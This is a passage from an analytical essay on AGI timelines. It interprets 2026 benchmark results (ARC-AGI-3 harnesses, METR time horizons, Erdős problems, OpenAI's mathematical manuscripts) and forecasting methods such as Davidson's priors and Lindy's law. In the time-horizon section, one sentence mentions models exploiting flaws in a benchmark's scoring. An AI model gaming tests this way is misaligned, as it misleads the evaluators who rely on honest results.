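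In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, gave Patel a similar list but a longer estimate. He said that agents needed to learn continually and get better at handling images and using computers before they could take over an employee's work, and that this would take about a decade. Khoja and Hiscott report his estimate as a forecast for AGI, although he was talking about agents. His forecast is pessimistic by the industry's standards, but it doesn't rely on an unknown idea.

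The best-known critics of language models usually have a replacement in mind. LeCun proposes JEPA. François Chollet, who defined intelligence in 2019 as efficiency in acquiring new skills, co-founded Ndea to combine neural networks with *program synthesis*, a search for short programs that explain a few examples. Marcus favors hybrids of neural networks and explicit symbolic rules. All three think the industry's main approach is inadequate. By the grading used here, their proposals are known but unproven. They can't all be the missing piece, and their disagreement suggests that none has earned general confidence.

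Marcus also tends to set a higher bar for AGI than the economic definition does. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Marcus fairly replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". But Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticizes Marcus for then switching from the definition he had helped write to ten criteria from a bet, several of which look more like tests for superintelligence.

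Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has a less clear position. In March 2026 he said he would bet that there is another architecture to find, as big a gain over the transformer as the transformer was over the LSTM. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as an admission that AGI requires one. The words he quotes don't establish that, because someone can believe that a better architecture exists and still think the present one would reach AGI with more compute. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the transformer needed 352 times less compute than the LSTM at 2023 budgets. A second gain of that size would greatly increase *g* without necessarily adding any ability that is now out of reach.

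Among people who build these systems, Sutskever comes closest to the concept claim. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been the age of scaling and that the field was now back in "the age of research", with bigger computers. He complained mainly that models generalise dramatically worse than people, which is the gap in learning from few examples. He thought this could probably be fixed and said he had opinions about how, but couldn't discuss them freely. The grade for that capability has to stay at "not known" until he or someone else publishes a method and shows it working.

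## Reading laboratory results for what they say about the remaining distance

AI companies announce new results almost every week, and enthusiasts and sceptics sometimes cite the same result for opposite conclusions. Most results are scores on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. To judge what a score says about the distance to AGI, it helps to ask four questions:

- What did the test measure?
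- Which *harness* did the testers use? This is the software around the model, which manages its memory, tools and attempts.
- How much did the result cost?
- Does the ability carry over to ordinary work?

### What a test measures

A test can be much narrower than its name suggests. Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1 to measure how well a system copes with novelty. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024, although developers had increased training compute many times over. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much compute.

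In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet argued that no amount of compute would have got GPT-4 to this level and that further progress depended on new ideas. In his view, older models retrieve patterns they have memorised, while o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning until it has put together a procedure for the puzzle at hand. (He was guessing, since OpenAI hadn't published how o3 works.)

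A skill that stays flat while compute grows is the kind of evidence the concept claim needs. But the idea that apparently ended the plateau was already known. Chollet mentions that Hassabis hinted in June 2023 that DeepMind was researching it, so a list drawn up that summer could have graded it "known but unproven". The plateau showed only that the models of the time lacked something, not that nobody could name it.

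A high score on ARC-AGI-1 is also weaker evidence of general intelligence than Chollet hoped when he designed the test. Brute-force search could solve up to half of the puzzles, and a combination of competition entries that used little computing power solved 81 percent of one private set, though none of these programs was generally intelligent. OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and that questions from widely used benchmarks have leaked into models' training data.

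Announcements are sometimes wrong about what happened. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In fact, the model had done a useful literature search. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, it had found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the problems, had missed.

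### ARC-AGI-3 and the two harnesses

ARC Prize released its third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. The best score at launch was 0.50 percent. In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra and reported two scores on the same day, 62.7 percent with its Standard harness and 99.9 percent with its Provider Adapter harness.

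The scores depend on how many actions the player takes compared with people, as well as on whether it solves the games, so they aren't percentages of games solved. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored about 48 percent on the public games, even though people can solve every game.

The harnesses differ in what they keep from the model's earlier steps. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained the problem in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8 percent. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of its moves and brief notes. Once that record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting older history, used *compaction*, in which the model summarises it. GPT-5.6 Sol's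 score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness has the same two features. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, gives the score and total cost at several levels of reasoning effort, three of which appear here.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
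| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

A sceptic can read the table as evidence that the harness produced the record. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. News reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the improvement is from 7.8 to 62.7 percent.

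The more favourable reading is that the Standard harness handicaps the model. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games and only lets the model keep its own train of thought. A person who forgot everything but a few jotted notes after each move would play badly too. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this reading, but it's reasonable under the economic definition of AGI, because an employer would use the model and its software together. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

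So 62.7 percent is the better figure for comparing models, and 99.9 percent is the better one for judging what a finished product can do. Progress since March has been very large even with the Standard harness. The adapter's success suggests that written memory is enough for a task as long as one of these games, but it doesn't test whether summaries of summaries would still work after six months in a job.

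Astra's action counts are more informative than either score. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. Its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected action counts to keep distinguishing people from AI, because it assumed that a machine would need far more exploration even when it succeeded.

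This bears directly on learning from few examples, one of the two abilities graded "not known" above. Astra learned unfamiliar rules from less experience than people needed, at least counting only experience within the game. But the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and a level takes far less learning than an occupation. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can, and it gives similar reasons for not calling Astra AGI.

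### What a result costs

The first demonstration of an ability is often very expensive. ARC Prize now estimates that o3's score of 87.5 percent cost $4,560 a puzzle, because the system made 1,024 attempts at each one. A person would do the same puzzle for about $5. The estimate has changed a great deal because ARC Prize had to base it on the prices of similar models. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported that it rose from about $3,000 to about $30,000 in 2025, before the present figure.

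By early 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.52 a puzzle, beating o3's best score from little more than a year earlier at about one 8,800th of the price. This comparison overstates the trend, because o3 gained its last 12 points through brute repetition. The price fell 50-fold from that of the o3 version that scored 75.7 percent at $26 a puzzle. Developers had also had another year to train on puzzles of this type. Even so, a demonstration that costs a thousand times as much as paying a person to do the same work can evidently become cheaper than the person quite soon.

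Researchers disagree about whether this is typical. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score had fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the benchmark. A paper from the same year by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, *The Price of Progress*, arrived at a more modest 5 to 10 times a year. Ord's concern about newer models' longer answers pulls in the other direction. The cost of a task is

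price per token × tokens used,

so if the price per token falls tenfold while the model uses 20 times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much.

Much of this disagreement comes from looking at two different prices. Epoch and Gundlach track the price of something AI could already do, whereas Ord is concerned with the price of its newest abilities, which can rise even as the price of older ones falls. The price of the newest abilities matters more for when AGI first exists, and how fast prices then fall matters more for how soon it spreads.

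More reasoning doesn't always raise the cost. In the table above, Astra's Standard harness run at maximum reasoning effort cost about half as much as its run with no reasoning. ARC Prize observed that once a model understands a game, it tends to finish efficiently, so extra reasoning can offset its own cost by preventing useless moves.

The cost of failed attempts is also easy to miss, because announcements usually give only the price of the successful one. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is an exception. It describes a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. Bloom chose the problems for their difficulty and interest. A model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and gets one attempt at each problem with a budget of $300.

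Of the five models that Epoch tested, only a pre-release version of Astra solved any problems, and it solved two, or 3 percent. Epoch then made many more attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and Astra solved three more. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Nearly all of that money was spent on problems that Astra never solved.

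With Lean, at least, nobody has to read the failures. In most jobs somebody does, and the expected cost of a completed task is roughly

(*c* + *v*) ÷ *p*,

where *c* is the cost of an attempt, *v* the cost of checking it and *p* the chance that it succeeds. Suppose that an attempt costs $1, checking takes $20 of a person's time and half of the attempts succeed. Each completed task then costs $42. Making the attempts free would save only $2, but raising the success rate to 80 percent would save almost $16. Cheaper inference makes little difference to work of this kind until models become more reliable or better at checking themselves.

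The 3 percent figure is also a poor guide to what AI can't do. Formalising a proof can be much harder than finding it. An earlier AI proof about another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them through a single release by OpenAI. Failure on a $300 budget in September was therefore weak evidence of what a laboratory could do in October.

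### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure AI in units of work. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve. In a simplified form,

odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)^*k*.

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *k* measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The model has a 50 percent chance of success when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is called the 50 percent time horizon. The horizon is measured in human working time, so a model with a horizon of ten hours may finish a ten-hour task in minutes.

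The 50 percent horizon overstates the length of task that anyone would give a model without supervision. For an illustrative *k* of 0.86, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks a fifth as long, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks about one two-hundredth as long. A 16-hour horizon would become about three hours at 80 percent and five minutes at 99 percent. Measured 50 and 80 percent horizons have also differed by about a factor of five. The 99 percent figure is an extrapolation, because a few badly designed tasks can make success rates that high hard to measure.

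Time horizons have grown from about an hour for the best model of early 2025 to at least 16 hours for one that METR evaluated in spring 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Its June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, and it didn't regard them as robust.

A small change in the results can produce a range that wide. If a model succeeds on 90 percent of one-hour tasks and 60 percent of eight-hour tasks, the curve through those points falls to 50 percent at about 13 hours, which is the model's horizon. If it succeeds on 80 percent of the eight-hour tasks instead, the curve is much flatter and the horizon is about 280 hours. With ten eight-hour tasks, the two cases differ by only two successes. Two results could easily change depending on whether the evaluators count runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring.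 Neither figure therefore shows whether the model can do seven weeks of work, and only tests with longer tasks could narrow the range.

### Whether it carries over to ordinary work

Even an accurate time horizon covers only tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In 2025 METR compared automatic scoring with human review on real software projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, passed the automatic tests in 38 percent of its attempts, but none of the code that reviewers read was ready to use. It lacked things like documentation and adequate tests of its own. Current models are much better, but passing automatic tests still doesn't mean that the work is acceptable.

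Rankings also change with the type of task. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, compared with 69.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. On GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional tasks, Gemini scored 40 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 57 percent. The abilities that helped Gemini with the puzzles were evidently not the ones that mattered most for the professional tasks.

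The Remote Labor Index, which the company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025, comes closer to the economic definition of AGI. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, including design, video, architecture and data analysis. Human judges decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects and GPT-5 on 1.7 percent. That same month, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. The Index results are a year old, which in this field makes them a poor measure of today's agents, but they still illustrate how little high marks on separate abilities may reveal about finished work. Many of the projects also depend on video, sound or three-dimensional models, where ordinary engineering may close much of the gap.

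Research is harder to test, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by using the questions behind unpublished papers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a rate, and authors may be hard to please about their own subject. But the agents failed in the part of the work that no automatic test covers, as one would expect if models lack judgement more than technical skill.

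### The mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 open problems, so roughly one in eleven led to something OpenAI considered significant. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 percent of the 372 families and special cases for another 27 percent.

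The setup and the cost look modest. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost all of the results from a single prompt. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. That average excludes the thousands of other problems on which, by OpenAI's count, the model failed. It also isn't a reliable guide to the most famous results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists some that didn't follow the standard procedure, including an advance related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

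About 42 percent of the main results come with a complete proof in Lean. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had done so for these results.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one had a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. It repaired 14 more. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre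 errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November.

If Sutherland is right, the release is far beyond anything an AI system had done in mathematics a year earlier. It is less clear whether the model formed new concepts, the other ability graded "not known". Leech and colleagues count only 21 percent of the results as counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most are proofs or disproofs of general statements, which need an argument, but that argument may only combine known ideas in a new way. Quanta Magazine describes an AI result from earlier in 2026 that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. This work is original and influential by any ordinary standard, but the branch of mathematics already existed.

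A clearer sign would be a new definition or theory that other mathematicians adopt because it makes many problems easier. Finding one in the manuscripts will take time, because even specialists struggle to read some of them. The model may also have begun to choose its own questions. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the problems, which were very specific or ran against expert opinion. OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked about this.

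A verified proof doesn't necessarily reveal the ideas behind it. An earlier OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, is an example. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team compared the written paper with its Lean proof and found they don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Readers who study the paper for new concepts may be studying the wrong proof until somebody works out what the Lean version does.

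OpenAI made larger claims on 26 October. It said it had proved the Kakeya conjecture, a geometrical problem about rotating a needle, in any number of dimensions, and had shown that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is mathematically sound. It released its work on Kakeya, but five physicists are still checking the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof before anyone else can see it, so for now that claim can't count as evidence for either side.

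Mathematics also shares software's advantage of answers that a computer can check. Marcus praised the ten results that OpenAI announced for Astra in August but warned that they don't establish a general ability to reason scientifically, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. A developer can also generate endless mathematical problems for practice, whereas cancer research offers neither advantage. The same article gives a reason to think that the ability isn't peculiar to one secret model. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that a public version of Claude had reproduced about half of the ten results within a day. (Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and problems that one model has just solved are a favourable sample for the next.)

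### Which half of the thesis each result affects

The falling price of solving ARC-AGI-1 puzzles is evidence against the hardware claim, but only the part about running costs. So is the low price of a typical mathematical result, if most of the manuscripts are correct. Both show that existing data centres can easily supply the computing power to run difficult reasoning. Neither gives a value for *R*, because one can't infer a model's training compute from its price per task, or add up the prices of puzzles and proofs to get the price of an AI that can do an accountant's job.

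The strongest result against the concept claim is Astra's efficient use of actions on ARC-AGI-3. By September, critics could no longer cite the 0.50 percent score, as they could in March, as proof that models can't learn unfamiliar rules. Learning an occupation from few examples remains "not known", though the result makes that grade look less secure. The manuscripts suggest that a system can do more research than many people assumed without forming concepts from raw observation, which weakens the argument that AGI requires that ability. They don't show a machine forming such concepts, because mathematicians had already supplied the definitions.

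The failures on paid projects and open-ended research are the best evidence for the claim that artificial general intelligence needs ideas no road map contains, and they limit how far anyone can generalise from results in games and proofs. But a shortage of training on work that nobody can score automatically could explain the failures equally well, and researchers can already name methods for that kind of training.

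Several of the most quoted figures are not evidence against either claim. The 37-point gap between Astra's two harnesses mostly reflects memory settings, and Epoch's 3 percent mostly reflects a $300 budget and the burden of writing Lean. A time horizon of 270 hours would be strong evidence against both claims if it reliably measured ordinary work, but it comes from extending a curve far beyond the tasks that METR could test.

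## Estimating when an unidentified breakthrough would arrive and be put to use

Learning an unfamiliar occupation from little practice and forming new concepts both still have the grade "not known". If AGI requires either ability, its date depends on an idea that nobody can describe. Nobody can name the year, but forecasters can estimate the chance that such an idea arrives by a given date from how long similar searches have taken and how long this one has already lasted. Gobble therefore went too far in taking the missing idea to mean that nobody can predict when AGI will come.

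### A probability from 70 years without success

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) asked when someone should expect AGI if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that AGI did not yet exist. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than the human. This definition is stricter than the economic one used here.

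He started with a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all one knows is that it has risen every day so far. Applied to AGI, the rule treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. After *n* failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). The formula gives a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91 percent within ten years, which is absurdly high for an ambitious project.

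Davidson therefore replaced the 2 with a much larger number:

chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (*N* + *n*),

where 1 ÷ *N* is the chance one would have given the very first year. His central choice for *N* was 300. The field usually dates itself from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 it had 70 failed years behind it, and the chance for the next year was 1 in 370. For the next ten years, one multiplies the chances of failure:

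369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379.

The chance of success is the remaining 10/379, or about 2.6 percent.

Seventy years of failure lowered the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from the first 70 years. A very low estimate has to come from the choice of *N*, which is mostly a matter of judgement.

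To choose *N*, Davidson compared AGI with 11 major scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years. Since such a list leaves out failures, he cut the implied odds to a 25 percent chance of success in 100 years, which gives an *N* of about 300. He also looked at notable mathematical conjectures, which had roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any year. He called all of these arguments fairly weak and favoured a range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The chance for the ten years from 2026 is 5.6 percent at the upper limit of that range and 0.9 percent at the lower.

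(The explainer Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives his first-year chance as 4 percent. That is actually his result for the whole period from 2020 to 2036, and using it as the first-year chance would nearly quadruple the estimate for the next decade.)

### Counting researchers or compute instead of years

A year of AI research in 2026 involves far more work than a year in 1960. Davidson allowed for this by redefining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He set the chance per trial so that a field growing by 4.3 percent a year, the long-run average for American research, would get the same forecast as before. Such a field goes through about four trials a year, while AI research, which had been growing by about 11 percent a year judging by published papers, went through about ten. Using the new definition raised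 his estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4 to 8 percent.

He also tried defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the compute of the largest training run. That raised the estimate to 15 percent, partly because he gave half the weight to versions that start counting failures much later than 1956. He had to guess the cost of the largest run by 2036, and used $100 million as a cautious figure and $100 billion as a bold one. The cautious figure is already out of date, because Grok 4's run used about 1,700 times the compute of GPT-3's, which cost about $4.6 million. Even if a dollar bought eight times as much compute by the time Grok 4 was trained, its run would have cost around $1 billion.

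The table extends his method to 2026, keeping his inputs and still counting from 1956. The new figure for compute uses the earlier projections of the largest run in 2035, which range from a scenario where growth slows after 2028 to one where fourfold growth continues throughout.

| One trial is | Chance of AGI from 2020 to 2036 | Chance over the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% | 2.6% |
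| 1% more researcher-years | 8% | 5% |
| 1% more compute in the largest run | 7% to 13% | 6% to 11% |

Most of the new figures are lower simply because less time remains and AGI hasn't arrived. The figures based on researchers and compute are still roughly two to four times the first figure, because both inputs have grown unusually fast. They also depend on that growth continuing, so a spending slowdown would support the hardware claim and also reduce the chance of finding a missing idea.

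Davidson combined the three ways of counting, set aside an initial 10 percent for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1 and 18 percent by 2036.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation takes no account of progress. It counts a year in which the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rises from under 1 to over 60 percent as a failure, just like a year in the 1970s when almost nothing happened. Davidson acknowledged this and thought it made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems of 2021 were nowhere near AGI. That reason for lowering them is much weaker now. Including the laboratory results of 2026 should probably raise the estimate well above 2.6 percent, although the method can't show how far.

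A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the approach useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial" to assign a sensible probability to. Research certainly isn't a series of identical trials. Davidson had already addressed this kind of objection by simulating a project that has to complete several steps in order. Success was much less likely in the early years than in his original model, but after about 50 years the two models' yearly chances of success were within a factor of two of each other. This holds only if the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain.

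The same condition matters if AGI needs several missing ideas. Davidson's estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2 to 5.4 percent when he assumed that AGI needs two independent achievements instead of one. He kept the chance of success in the first 100 years at about 25 percent, and needing two achievements makes early success less likely, so more of that 25 percent falls in later decades. The estimate could fall if a forecaster knew that both achievements were still missing. Two capabilities are graded "not known" in this report, though a single idea might supply both.

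### Estimating from breakthroughs that did happen

The blogger Scott Alexander reaches a very different answer in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He estimates when another idea as big as the transformer will arrive using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *T* years will probably last about another *T*. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so he expects a comparable idea in about nine more years, with a 25 percent chance in the next three. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so he expects an advance that big in 16 more years, with a 25 percent chance in about the next five.

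These figures fit a simple formula:

chance of waiting more than *t* years = *T* ÷ (*T* + *t*).

With *T* = 9, the chance of a transformer-sized idea within ten years is 10/19, or 53 percent. With *T* = 369, the same formula gives the 2.6 percent above. The two forecasts use the same mathematics but differ because Davidson counts the arrival of AGI, which has never happened, while Alexander counts large advances, which happen fairly often.

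The concept claim depends on a particular idea, so neither count quite fits it. The next great advance might be something else, such as a cheaper way to do what models can already do. If one transformer-sized idea in five would supply the missing ability, the chance of getting it within ten years would be roughly one in ten, ignoring the possibility that several such ideas arrive.

Alexander also drew up his list of past breakthroughs with hindsight, from the ideas that led to today's language models. The list has a 43-year gap between the multilayer neural networks of 1967 and the deep learning of 2010. A forecaster using Lindy's law in 1977 would have expected the next advance around 1987, and given it only a 23 percent chance of taking until 2010 or later. Alexander thinks the law now overstates the wait because the number of AI researchers is growing very quickly. That's plausible, but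 researchers may also find the easier ideas first, which would lengthen the wait for later ones.

### From an idea to its large-scale use

An idea has little effect until someone develops it and trains a large model with it. Researchers introduced *attention*, a technique that lets a network weigh which parts of its input matter most for each part of its output, in 2014 to improve machine translation. In 2017 a team at Google built the transformer, which relied on attention and dropped the component that read a sentence one word at a time. OpenAI released GPT-3, a large transformer, in 2020, six years after the introduction of attention and three years after the first transformer.

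The next case was quicker. In 2022 researchers showed that language models solve more problems if the prompt leads them to write out their reasoning step by step. By 2024 OpenAI was training models to reason this way without such a prompt.

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), with contributions from 75 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was more cautious. It described fundamental breakthroughs as rare and said that applying one could take many years. It was finished in May 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so it couldn't count the two-year case, but the experts might not have called step-by-step reasoning fundamental anyway. The 43 years between multilayer networks and modern deep learning are a better example of what they had in mind. They also disagreed about future progress. Some expected a slowdown,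 while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely.

The short cases are all successes of the past 12 years, so they can't show how long a typical idea takes to be put to use, but they do suggest what causes the delay. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT to building up scale, which companies have now done. The growth in computing power supports this explanation. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which the largest data centre of mid-2026 could perform in about six minutes at 40 percent of its peak speed.

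The compute helps only if the new idea suits existing chips. An idea that needed a new kind of processor would have to wait for factories to make it. EUV lithography, for example, took nearly two decades to get from the road maps into mass production. A method that learns from months of experience on the job would also be slow to test, however many chips the developer owned.

Nobody can scale up an idea before having it, so the lag before large-scale use has to be added to the wait for the idea. Companies can build the hardware during that wait. If the next transformer-sized idea is the one AGI needs, its median arrival date under Lindy's law is 2035. Large-scale use would follow in 2037 with a two-year lag or in 2041 with a six-year lag. With the same lags, the 25 percent chance of an idea by 2029 becomes a 25 percent chance of large-scale use by 2031 or 2035. Needing a breakthrough therefore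 doesn't by itself mean AGI is far off, although needing an idea much rarer than the transformer might.

### Telling when money could finish the job

At some point, building AGI might require only money and organisation, not new ideas. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, call this point the *runway*. Researchers would by then have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and would understand the remaining questions well enough for a huge engineering project to answer them within a few years. The model for such a project is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. At their peaks, it and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4 percent of US economic output, equivalent to some $80 billion a year in 2020.

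Spending money too early doesn't produce such progress. Levin and Maas write that if the US government had spent 40 percent of national output on nuclear weapons in 1932, it probably still wouldn't have had a bomb by 1935. Physicists hadn't yet divided the problem into parts that separate teams could work on, such as enriching uranium and shaping the explosives. Levin and Maas call this divisibility the problem's *surface area*. They describe six signs that it has become large enough for spending to help, and the table applies these signs to 2026.

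| Sign | Evidence in 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A list of sub-problems that would add up to AGI | Methods exist for most missing capabilities, but not all, and definitions of AGI differ | Partly |
| A known relation between resources and results | Scaling laws predict a model's error but not its skills, and estimates of *R* vary enormously | No |
| Progress that depends on capital more than on rare discoveries | Spending has driven most of the growth in compute, but some leading researchers think new ideas matter more again | Partly |
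| Several approaches to each obstacle | Researchers are developing rival methods for memory, planning and world models | Yes |
| Quick feedback | A computer can check code and proofs quickly, but other work may take months to judge | Partly |
| Well-informed organisations acting as though AGI is within reach | Four technology companies were already investing over $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure in 2025 | Yes, with doubts |

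The last sign has changed most. In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the field probably hadn't reached the runway, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year. They expected that private companies couldn't afford a sprint and only the richest governments could attempt one. Yet the $300 billion figure from Sarma and colleagues is nearly four times Levin and Maas's estimate for a Manhattan-sized project.

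That spending is weaker evidence than it looks. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies that invest the most are often the ones making the boldest forecasts, so their spending doesn't independently confirm those forecasts. A company may also invest because it fears falling behind, even if it doesn't believe AGI is close. And data centres earn money from ordinary AI products, whereas an atomic bomb project had no other customers.

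Organisations can also misjudge how close they are to AGI. From 1983 to 1993 the US defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which pursued something like AGI. Levin and Maas conclude that DARPA wrongly believed it was close enough for a large, concentrated effort to succeed. In 2026 the relation between resources and results is unclear, which suggests that developers don't have a complete road map, even though the money and the variety of approaches look like a final push.

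There may never be a runway, because a single cheap discovery could suddenly turn existing systems into AGI without any stage at which a large project would have helped. Levin and Maas thought this would be surprising, because the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and similar efforts all needed large-scale engineering. But they chose those examples because they were large engineering projects, so the examples are weak evidence that AGI would need one too. The possibility also matters more than it did in 2020, because far more computing power is now available to put such a discovery to use.

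### AI systems that do AI research

All these estimates would change if AI sped up the search for ideas. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the system four to eight hours.

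Anthropic reported the same month that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the share Claude led. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research and development.

The 26 percent share and the lack of a doubling are compatible. Suppose that the share measures working time, that the tasks have to follow one another, and that AI finishes its part instantly. The remaining 74 percent takes as long as before, so the greatest possible speed-up is

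1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35.

Under these assumptions, the pace can't double until AI takes over half of the work. Sarma and colleagues happen to use the same threshold when they write that forecasters who expect AGI to take a long time should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than 50 percent of AI research. In practice, progress could speed up sooner, because tasks can overlap and AI can run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. It could also speed up later, because a person has to check the AI's work.

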